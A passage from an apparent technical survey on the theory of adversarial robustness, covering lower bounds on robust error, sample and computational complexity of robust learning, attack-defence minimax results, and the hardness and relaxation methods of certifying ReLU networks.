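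Trained networks still got easier to fool as the images got larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks at resolutions from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400. For the most robust network at each resolution, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20, depending on the dataset. A classifier for large images could avoid this drop by averaging neighbouring pixels and passing the shrunken image to the network for small ones. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would tolerate about as much change per pixel as the small network does. The drop therefore does not reveal a limit on all classifiers. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers an explanation for why training produces less robust networks. When data occupy few dimensions of a large space, many directions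 lead away from them, and a boundary that separates the data well can still pass close by in those directions.

### When concentrated data allow robustness

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, assume that a robust classifier exists and derive a property the data must have. If $d$-dimensional inputs are scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, and some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at ℓ2 budget $r$, then for at least one class, a share 1 − δ of its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most $e^{-dr}$ times that of the region the classifier assigns to it. This is because points that withstand the adversary must lie at least $r inside their region, and removing a layer of thickness $r$ from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all its volume.

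This condition is less severe than it sounds. Removing an outer shell of thickness 0.01 from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume, but the remaining ball has radius 0.99.

Small volume alone does not make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Each class must have a set that holds all but δ of its probability, and at most a share γ of the class may lie within $2r$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It predicts each class on that class's set and within $r$ of it, with adjustments where these regions overlap.

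In one of their examples, on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a point $P$ and its density grows without limit towards $P$, while the other class is spread evenly over the rest. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing in this case because the density is unbounded. A hyperplane separates the classes robustly, and concentration of measure helps the defender by keeping nearly all of the second class about a quarter of the way round the sphere from $P$.

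Pal and colleagues also cite human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist for photographs. If the correct label of an image is whatever people see in it, this is almost true by definition at budgets too small to affect what they see. But human vision doesn't show how to build such a classifier, and people have never faced an adversary who can test millions of altered images on them. Certificates are firmer evidence. Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a budget of 36/255, which rules out a general impossibility at that budget for those test images.

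### The best possible robust error

For larger budgets, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, determine the lowest possible robust error on a given set of images from two equally frequent classes. Two images from different classes conflict, as B and D do, if they are within $2r$ of each other, because any classifier can then be made to misclassify at least one of them. If $m$ is the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed from the $N$ images without reusing an image, the robust error is at least $m/N$, and they prove that some classifier achieves this.

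For general distributions, optimal transport replaces the pairing. The lowest possible robust error is $(1-T)/2$, where $T$ is the smallest amount of probability mass that must move farther than $2r$ to turn one class's distribution into the other's.

In the plane with an ℓ2 budget of 2, D conflicts with both A and B but can be paired with only one of them, so the best possible robust error is 25%. The diagonal classifier has a robust error of 50%. A classifier that separates A and B from C but is not robust at D does better. Once the budget passes 2.09, B also conflicts with C. The points then form two conflicting pairs, A with D and B with C, and no classifier can have a robust error below 50%.

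Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 images from each of two classes. On CIFAR-10, robust training stopped working at a budget of about 1.5, compared with 3.8 on MNIST, even though the CIFAR-10 classes are further apart. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends the bound to more classes, where an adversary can also bring three or more images together. It compares the bound for the full training sets with the best certified models of the time:

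| Images | ℓ2 budget | Error of best certified model | Lower bound for any classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0% |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0% |

On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), the error of a network trained to resist attacks did not fall much below 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing, at an attack budget where the bound is close to zero.

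A bound of zero means only that no two training images from different classes are within $2r$ of each other. A classifier could achieve it by memorising those images. New photographs will fall between the old ones, so the bound for the whole distribution may be higher. The calculation therefore does not rule out robustness at these budgets, but it does not prove that a robust classifier exists for photographs in general.

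### Accuracy against robustness

The most robust classifier may be less accurate on unaltered inputs. Tsipras and colleagues proved this in 2019 for an invented distribution, which Dohmatob restates. In it, the label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 70% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of many other features is noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted very slightly towards the label.

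Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with its mean shifted by 0.03 toward the correct label. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can reverse the shift in every weak feature, and the same rule is then right 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is too large for this adversary to flip, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 70% of the time with or without the adversary.

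Any classifier with an accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most 7δ/3, so 99% accuracy leaves at most 2.3% under attack. The bound comes from inputs whose weak features point to +1 and whose strong feature points to −1. These make up 30% of inputs with label +1, and an accurate classifier must output +1 on nearly all of them. After the adversary shifts the weak features, the same inputs make up 70% of those with label −1, for which +1 is wrong. The factor 7/3 is the ratio of 70 to 30.

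The trade-off depends on the data and the norm. If the classes are more than $2r$ apart, one classifier can have zero error and zero robust error. Overlapping classes can also avoid a conflict. Bhagoji and colleagues show that, for two Gaussian classes of the same shape, a single classifier is optimal at every budget if the adversary's norm matches that shape, as with spherical classes and an ℓ2 adversary. An ℓ∞ adversary can produce a conflict on the same spherical classes. For example, a feature whose class averages are +0.05 and −0.05 helps when there is no attack, but an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can erase the difference between those averages.

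*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (late 2026) shows that, near any given part of the data, the optimal robust boundary and the most accurate one differ by at most a constant times the budget, and that this scaling does not worsen with dimension. The result requires a smooth boundary and label odds that change clearly across it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (late 2026) proves that the trade-off also affects simplified language-model architectures that learn a task from examples in their input.

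*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) separates the error caused by the attack from the error caused by having too few examples. In the worst case, the attack causes error even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. This error is proportional to the adversary's budget when the problem is smooth enough and few inputs have nearly even odds of either label. Otherwise it can shrink more slowly than the budget, so a much weaker adversary can still cause considerable error.

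## Whether a robust classifier can be learned

A training algorithm has limited examples and limited time. Either limit can keep it from finding a robust classifier, even when one exists and ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve.

### Tasks that need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, describe a task on which a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy but not for robustness. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

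$$x = y\theta + \sigma z,$$

where $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ that the learner does not know, and $z$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the $d$ features. The learner multiplies its one example by the label and uses the result, $w = yx$, as a list of weights. It then predicts +1 for a new input whenever the weighted sum of the features is positive.

Suppose there are a million features, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 19. Each learned weight is then the true value plus noise with standard deviation 19. The classifier errs on only about 0.3% of new inputs, because the noise mostly cancels over a million features while the true values add up. But an adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 can move every feature against the sign of its weight. The effect of each move is proportional to the size of the weight, so the noise no longer cancels, and the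 robust error is nearly 100%. If the learner averages 25 examples instead of using one, the noise in each weight falls to 3.8 and the robust error to about 0.2%.

Averaging $n$ examples leaves noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ in each weight. An adversary with budget $r$ can then lower the classifier's score by roughly $r\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ per feature, while the true signal adds 1 per feature, so robustness takes about $r^2\sigma^2$ examples. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma$ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. When $\sigma$ is at that limit, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like $r^2\sqrt{d}$.

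No learning algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues show that if the entries of θ are random and the learner has fewer than a constant times $r^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples, its expected robust error is at least $(1-1/d)/2$, hardly better than always giving the same answer. The proof resembles a two-point argument. With so few examples, the best estimate of each entry of θ is smaller than $r$, so the adversary can subtract the whole estimate from inputs labelled +1 and add it to inputs labelled −1. The two classes then look alike to a learner that has seen only the training data. This adversary moves all inputs of a class by the same amount without knowing the classifier, so the theorem also covers a distribution shift that does not target a particular model.

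How many more examples robust learning needs depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose features are all +1 or −1, each matching its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many examples to be robust, but a learner that first rounds every feature to +1 or −1 needs only one, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and rounding their pixels made classifiers nearly as robust to moderate attacks as the best methods of the time. On CIFAR-10, a network learned to classify all its training images correctly even under attack, but it classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

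Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reply that the extra examples need no labels. In the task with a million features, the classifier built from one labelled example is right 99.7% of the time. It can label further inputs itself, and averaging these examples gives a classifier almost as good as one built from correctly labelled examples. In experiments on CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images improved both robust and ordinary accuracy over the best earlier robust models. The images improved robustness only when combined with robust training, since ordinary training on the same data gave 96.4% accuracy and no robustness. The learner still has to collect the extra inputs, so the √d factor in the number of examples remains.

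### Which label counts

The number of examples needed also depends on whether robust error uses the correct label of the original input or of the moved input. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the moved input's label and use it to study monotone conjunctions, which are rules that output "true" when every bit in some chosen set is 1.

If inputs are random strings of 1,000 bits and a rule labels an input true only when 40 particular bits are all 1, a random input is labelled true about once in 10¹² draws. A million examples will therefore almost certainly all be labelled false. A second rule that used 40 entirely different bits would almost certainly give them the same labels. An adversary who can flip up to 20 bits can make the second rule true on about 56% of inputs while the first stays false. By the two-point argument, every classifier then has a robust error of at least 28% under one of the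 two rules.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that for inputs of $n$ random bits, no polynomial number of examples is enough if the adversary's budget grows faster than $\log n$. If the budget is at most a constant times $\log n$, a polynomial number is enough, because a short conjunction is true often enough for the learner to identify its bits, and the adversary can rarely make a long one true. The positive result holds for all distributions in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor.

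If the classifier is scored against the original label, the 40-bit task becomes trivial. A classifier that always answers "false" is wrong about once in 10¹² inputs, and no adversary can change its answer. The threshold therefore matters only when the classifier must follow the true rule on inputs the adversary has substantially changed. It also applies only to learners that receive random examples. A learner that can request labels for inputs of its choice needs 1,000 requests. It starts from all ones and switches off one bit at a time to find out which bits matter.

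If the distribution is unrestricted, almost no class of rules can be learned robustly under the moved-label definition. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data, and the correct label is either the first bit or the second. No amount of data shows which rule is correct, but flipping either bit makes the two rules disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues extend this argument to every class of rules except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

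### Learning for every distribution

With the original label, by contrast, any class of classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable. Here a learner must come close to the best classifier in a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers, on every distribution. The VC dimension $v$ of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, it is 3. A class is learnable in the ordinary sense exactly when $v$ is finite.

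Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning if the learner may output a classifier from outside the class. For some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no learner restricted to the class can learn robustly, however many examples it has. This rules out a guarantee for idealised adversarial training, which chooses the classifier in the class with the fewest errors on attacked training examples.

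A majority vote over members of the class, which need not belong to the class, avoids the problem. In the bad cases, an adversary can, by moving inputs slightly, fool any member the learner might choose, but different members fail on different inputs. Only a few members are wrong on any one moved input, so the others outvote them.

The 2019 method could need a number of examples exponential in $v$. Two papers from 2026 removed this cost: Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and soon afterwards Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. If some member of the class has zero robust error, then

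$$n = C\,\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\eta}$$

examples are enough to reach a robust error of at most η with probability $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a constant. Ordinary learning needs the same number up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove a matching result for classes in which no member is perfectly robust, with $\eta^2$ in place of η.

Their learner trains a model on every subset of the training set, choosing a member of the class that withstands the adversary on that subset, and takes a majority vote. To bound the error, they leave out each example in turn and attack it. Suppose the vote fails on $q$ of these examples, and fix one altered version of each that fools it. A model can be wrong on an altered version only if its subset omitted the original example. A model that is wrong on many of them must therefore come from a subset that omitted all those examples, and such subsets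 are exponentially rare. A class of VC dimension $v$ can also produce only a limited number of different error patterns. If $q$ were much larger than $v$, these rare patterns would together produce too few errors to sway the votes, and counting them gives $q \le 60v$. With a VC dimension of 10 and 60,000 examples, the expected robust error is therefore at most about 1%.

This is consistent with the √d gap. The new bound holds for the worst distribution, and linear classifiers with a million features have a VC dimension of about a million, so in the worst case they need millions of examples with or without an adversary. The Gaussian task is much easier, and an adversary raises the number of examples it requires from one to about 25.

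Voting can require many training runs. Montasser's method trains a number of models proportional to the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$ for a class of VC dimension $v$. For some classes, no learner that accesses the class only through robust training runs can avoid this. If such a class has VC dimension 10, the learner needs at least 2,047 runs regardless of how many examples it has, whereas three runs are enough for ordinary learning. For linear classifiers the two dimensions are equal, so the number of runs is modest. All of these counts treat a robust training run as a single step, though even one run may be infeasible.

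### Robust classifiers that take too long to find

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task where there are enough examples to identify a robust classifier, but no efficient learner can find one. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient procedure can tell from a truly random one. In this task, one class consists of truly random strings of, say, 1,000 bits, and the other consists of the generator's outputs from 500-bit seeds.

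A robust classifier for this task exists. There are at most 2⁵⁰⁰ outputs among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and fewer than one random string in a billion lies within 100 bit flips of any output. A classifier that checks whether an input is within 50 flips of an output therefore withstands an adversary who flips 50 bits. But computing this classifier efficiently would break the generator, so for an ordinary generator no efficient classifier does much better than guessing.

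Bubeck and colleagues make an efficient classifier possible by using a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that lets its holder recognise the outputs. The key consists of the prime factors of a large number $N$. A learner with unlimited time could single out the right key by testing every possible key against a number of examples proportional to the key's length. A learner that succeeded in polynomial time would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, under which nobody can feasibly tell squares from certain non-squares in arithmetic modulo $N$ without knowing the factors of $N$.

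This task is too hard to learn even without an adversary, so Bubeck and colleagues add a coordinate containing the label to each input. Ordinary learning becomes trivial, but an adversary can overwrite the coordinate, and every efficient learner then does no better than guessing on some version of the task.

Degwekar and colleagues found a weakness in this construction. The efficient classifier can use the key to recognise only exact outputs of the generator, so it has to try undoing every possible combination of flips. For 1,000 bits, it can feasibly try the roughly 166 million combinations of three flips, but not the roughly 3 × 10²³ combinations of ten. This classifier, which the learner fails to find, is therefore efficient only against a fixed, small number of flips.

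They fix this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a decoder can undo changes. Each input encodes a random string $x$ and one further bit. This bit is $F_k(x)$ in one class and the opposite in the other, where $F_k$ is a function that looks random to anyone without the key $k$. Anyone with the key can decode the input and check the bit, even after an adversary has changed an eighth of the input. Learning to do this from examples would mean predicting $F_k$ without the key. The construction again includes a label that the adversary can overwrite, and it assumes only that one-way functions exist.

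Gourdeau and colleagues make an even weaker assumption, that some ordinary learning task is hard. They repeat every bit of the input $2k+1$ times, so that $k$ flips cannot change the majority in any block, and then append the label. A learner that withstands $k$ flips cannot rely on the appended label, so it would have to solve the original task.

### What the hardness would imply

In all these tasks, a designer has added an easy but fragile clue to a problem that is hard by construction. It is unclear whether photographs have this structure. Degwekar and colleagues argue that they probably do not. In support, they prove a converse result that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient algorithm can learn, then one-way functions exist.

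Suppose an adversary can alter examples from both classes. The altered classes are far apart, since a robust classifier can distinguish them. If no efficient algorithm can learn to do so from examples, the two altered classes are enough to build a one-way function. Under some further natural conditions, the task also gives a weak form of public-key encryption. So either the task has an efficient robust learner, or it is a new source of cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues would find it very surprising to get cryptography from image classification, so they hope that efficient robust learners for natural tasks exist but have not been found yet.

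This is an argument from plausibility, since most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist. The converse also requires a single adversary that defeats every efficient learner. If a different adversary defeated each learner, robust learning could fail without yielding any cryptography.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

Computational hardness can also hinder the adversary. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs a classifier that efficient adversaries cannot fool, even though adversarial examples exist. Each input carries a digital signature, a short code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match. An adversary with unlimited time could forge a signature for an altered input, but an efficient one cannot.

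Each input includes the checking key, encoded with an error-correcting code so that an adversary with a small budget cannot replace it. In another construction, the classifier must always give an answer, and its robust error is almost zero against efficient adversaries but about 50% against computationally unlimited ones. Garg and colleagues also prove a converse, that any such gap between efficient and unlimited adversaries, on a task whose inputs are easy to generate, implies that some problems in NP are hard on random instances.

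Standard certificates hold against every possible change, so they cannot benefit from an adversary's computational limits. Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates that cover only efficient adversaries. Their own construction does not carry over directly to photographs, because photographs are usually unsigned. The signature check would also reject a photograph after any harmless change, such as compression. For some tasks, the adversary's computational limits don't help at all. When the bits of an input are independent, efficient adversaries can find adversarial examples by changing a vanishing share of them.

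### Either one attack or one defence

The results so far assume an attacker with a perturbation budget. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025; revised October 2026) drops the budget and lets the attacker submit any input. In return, the defender may flag inputs as suspicious as well as label them. Both parties are circuits, and a circuit's size is its number of logic gates, which roughly corresponds to running time.

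A *transferable attack* is a single procedure that produces inputs on which every defender up to a given size makes many mistakes, and which none of these defenders flags at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs. An *adversarial defence* is a published model with low error on natural inputs and a published flagging rule that uses some private randomness. Against every attacker up to a given size, either the model answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or the rule flags them at a different rate from natural ones.

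These definitions are not opposites. If no transferable attack exists, each attacker loses to some defender, but it could be a different defender each time. Gluch and colleagues prove that for classification, a large enough difference in size closes this gap. Take a size $S$ and a task that circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$ can learn. Then at least one of the following exists:

- a transferable attack of size about $S$ that defeats every defender smaller than about $\sqrt{S}$;
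- an adversarial defence of size about $S$ that withstands every attacker smaller than about $\sqrt{S}$.

The proof treats the contest between attacker and defender as a game, represented by a table with a row for every small attacker, a column for every small defender, and entries that measure how well each defender does against each attacker. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, either some random mixture of attackers does well against every small defender, or some random mixture of defenders does well against every small attacker. A nearly optimal mixture needs only about $\sqrt{S}$ circuits of size about $\sqrt{S}$ each, so a circuit of size about $S$ can contain all of them. If the successful mixture is one of defenders, the defence publishes an ordinary trained model and flags some of the inputs on which the mixture disagrees with it. These disagreements are informative because only one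 of the two labels can be correct.

If a defence exists, the defender can use it. If a transferable attack exists, no defender within the size limit can withstand it, and Głuch and colleagues conclude that there is no point in trying harder at that size, though a larger defender may still succeed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the result, included a third possibility, a hidden watermark that proves who trained a model. It also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a defender facing an attacker with budget $T$ should have a budget of about $T^2$.

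The theorem does not determine which alternative holds for a given task, but Gluch and colleagues give an example of each. If public-key encryption exists, some easily learned tasks have a transferable attack. The task of learning a cut-off on a number line has a defence, which flags every input between the highest example labelled "below" and the lowest one labelled "above". The model can be wrong only in that interval, so the defence works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

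The guarantees are weaker than the words "attack" and "defence" suggest. For a task on which the learner can reach 1% error, the attack makes every small defender wrong on at least 10% of its inputs. The defence either keeps errors below 25% or flags attacks and natural inputs at rates that differ by at least 0.005 percentage points. If it flags about half of natural inputs, detecting so small a difference could take hundreds of millions of inputs, and would not reveal which of them came from an attacker.

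### Computing after the input arrives

A generative task, such as writing a proof, has many valid answers to the same question. The disagreement check no longer works because two correct answers can differ. Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the difference in size is slightly less than quadratic.

On this task, a defender that computes after seeing the question can beat every fixed model. Each question contains the state of a long calculation that nobody can shorten, even with many processors in parallel. If the calculation has run for $\ell$ steps, a valid answer must carry it at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further. A fixed model can output only states computed during training, and encryption prevents it from detecting which questions require later ones. The defender can continue from the state in the question.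 If training and the attack each take about 10¹² steps, the defender needs about a million more steps to answer, apart from the overhead of working on encrypted data.

No fixed model that runs in far less than $\sqrt{S}$ time can match this, even if it is trained for time $S$. The same result holds for data instead of time in a second task, where the defender trains on $K$ examples and then draws about $\sqrt{K}$ fresh ones per question. Both results rest on strong cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of encryption that allows computation on encrypted data.

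The advantage does not extend to classification, where a defender can publish a fixed model and use the extra computation in its flagging rule. This works because any disagreement between the model and the rule exposes an error. It remains open whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a quadratic difference in size, and whether some classification task has neither at a smaller difference.

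Experiments with extra computation at the time of use have had mixed results. Gluch and colleagues cite Zaremba and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models usually withstand attacks better when they compute for longer, and Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that this gain can reverse if the attacker sees the reasoning. For image classifiers, Croce and colleagues (2022) tested several defences that adapt to each input. None improved on fixed models once the attacks took the defence into account, and all required more computation per prediction.

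## Whether the robustness of a given network can be proved

Once a network is trained, the remaining task is to prove that no input within the perturbation budget changes its prediction. The earlier reduction from satisfiability showed that no sound and complete certifier is fast for every classifier on bits unless P = NP. One might hope that neural networks are easier to verify, because they take real numbers as inputs and combine them in a restricted way.

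Proving robustness is hard for ReLU networks, which most of the theorems concern. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs the total $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise, written $\text{ReLU}(z)$. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is a linear function, and its largest value over a box is easy to compute. But the number of on-off combinations can double with every neuron. *Reluplex* (2017), by Katz and colleagues, introduced an early exact verifier and tested it on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. These networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons, but a single check could take a few hours, according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by Weng, Zhang and colleagues.

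### From a formula to a network

Katz and colleagues also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as satisfiability but no harder. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired gaps in the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. Their extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), spells out a reduction that needs only one hidden layer of neurons between input and output.

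Take the earlier formula "(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *c*) and (not *b* or not *c*)", and let the three inputs be any numbers from 0 to 1. The network computes

$$y = |a-\tfrac12| + |b-\tfrac12| + |c-\tfrac12| - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b) - \text{ReLU}(a-c) - \text{ReLU}(b+c-1).$$

The network has nine neurons, because each absolute value takes two: $|z| = \text{ReLU}(z) + \text{ReLU}(-z)$. Each absolute value is at most ½, which it reaches only if its variable is exactly 0 or 1. Each subtracted term represents one clause. When the variables are 0 or 1, the term is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The output therefore reaches 1.5 only at an input of zeros and ones that makes the formula true. For example, the output is 1.5 at 010 but 0.5 at 000, where the first clause is false.

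The network now predicts "red" if $y$ is at least 1.5 and "blue" otherwise, and a certifier must determine whether its prediction at (½, ½, ½) is stable within an ℓ∞ budget of ½. The output at that point is 0, so the prediction is blue. The budget covers the whole cube, so the prediction is stable exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. For $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, the same construction gives $2n+m$ neurons and a threshold of $n/2$. Hard formulas have three variables per clause, which adds one term inside each clause neuron.

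Showing that verification is no harder than satisfiability requires a short, easily checked proof that an attack exists. Katz and colleagues used the attacking input itself as this proof, but did not show that it can be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which neurons are on. Given the list, finding the input is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Verification can therefore be done in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, however many inputs they have.

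Other restrictions do less to make the problem easier. It stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant is limited to three values (one negative, zero and one positive). *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness for networks only four neurons wide that run repeatedly on their own output. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of inputs $d$ and the number of layers are both fixed, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption, the exponent has to grow with $d$.

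*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verification can remain hard even when a little random noise destroys any exact coincidences among a network's weights. The proof starts from the fact that it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. With 600 clauses, the largest output of Soltanalian's network is 200 in the satisfiable case and at most 180 in the other, and the verifier has to decide whether it exceeds 190. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048 in every weight typically moves the output by no more than about 5, so the right answer almost always stays the same. A sound and complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise would therefore give a fast randomized algorithm for every problem in NP. The theorem concerns networks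 built to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks resemble them.

### Approximating the safe radius

A certifier would be very useful even if the radius it certified were only guaranteed to be at least half the true safe radius, which is the distance from an input to the nearest one with a different prediction. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a radius within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ of the true one for networks with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. For 10,000 neurons, $\ln n$ is about 9. The proof translates set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the given sets as possible, into a verification problem. It applies only to the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates.

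For a network's largest output, the situation is worse still: Froese and colleagues show that approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard.

These results, too, concern worst cases. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues computed certified radii within a factor of two or three of the exact ones, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

### Interval arithmetic

Fast certifiers like theirs are sound but incomplete. The simplest uses interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range that is sure to contain it. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

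$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Its output is 1 for negative $x$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 1$, and stays there. Suppose that the network answers "red" whenever the output is below 1.5, which is always. A certifier has to confirm this for the input 1 with a budget of 1, so $x$ lies between 0 and 2. The first neuron's output then lies in [0, 2]. The second neuron receives a number in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Combining the ranges gives

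$$1 - [0,2] + [0,1] = [-1, 2].$$

The true range is [0, 1], but the computed upper bound of 2 exceeds 1.5, so the certifier outputs "not verified". The output could be 2 only if the first neuron gave 0, which requires $x=0$, and the second gave 1, which requires $x=2$. Interval arithmetic loses precision at the addition because it does not track that both neurons receive the same $x$.

A different network computes the same function:

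$$g(x) = \text{ReLU}(1 - \text{ReLU}(x)).$$

Here the ranges are [0, 2] after the first neuron, [−1, 1] after the subtraction and [0, 1] at the end, and this final range is exact. Whether robustness can be proved this way therefore depends on both the function and how the network computes it.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded region and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and on which interval arithmetic, applied to any box of inputs, gives the function's range over that box to within δ. The construction cuts the function's graph into thin horizontal slices and builds a small network for each, whose interval output cannot exceed the height of the slice. On any box, only the slices near the function's lowest and highest values there can be imprecise,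 so the errors do not add up over all slices. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the theorem to other activation functions.

The theorem implies that every accurate, robust network has a near-copy that interval arithmetic can certify, but gives no practical way to find one. The construction lays a grid over the input space. With ten points along each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the grid would have 10³⁰⁷² points.

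Two years later, the same three researchers proved a seemingly opposite result. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) place three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the labels minus, plus and minus. A classifier can withstand every perturbation smaller than 1 at all three points, but no ReLU network allows interval arithmetic to prove this for every perturbation budget below 1.

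To be robust to all of these perturbations, the network's output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it must be exactly zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at two such points, then for some smaller interval strictly between them, the range computed by interval arithmetic includes that output. Here that output is zero, so the certifier cannot confirm that the network's output is positive on the smaller interval.

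The theorems are consistent because their quantifiers are in a different order. For any single budget below 1, some network passes the interval test at all three points. With a budget of 0.99, for example, the function $1-|x|$, continued suitably beyond the outer points, stays at least 0.01 from zero on all the relevant intervals, and the theorem of Baader and colleagues allows a tolerance smaller than that. As the budget approaches 1, this margin shrinks to zero, and no fixed network has a small enough tolerance for every budget.

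Depth also affects whether robustness can be proved. Mirman and colleagues show that no network with one hidden layer passes the interval test at a budget of 0.5 on nine points spaced two apart on a line with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly, and a deeper one can also pass the test.

They offer their results as an explanation for the low certified accuracy of trained networks. But the three-point theorem applies only when budgets may come arbitrarily close to half the distance between the classes. No two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes lie within an ℓ2 distance of 4, so half the ℓ∞ distance between any such pair is more than 9/255. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 2/255 and 8/255, so the theorem does not rule out an interval-certifiable network for these images.

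### Convex relaxations

A certifier can lose less precision by keeping track of how neurons depend on the input. If the number $z$ entering a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, the neuron's output $v$ satisfies

$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le \tfrac12(z+1).$$

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's bent graph. A linear program can then find the largest and smallest network outputs that satisfy all the inequalities. For the network $f$ above, this gives the exact range [0, 1].

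It fails on the larger of two numbers, $\max(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 1. Interval arithmetic gives 2, and the triangle gives

$$x_2 + \tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1) = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2+1) \le 1.5.$$

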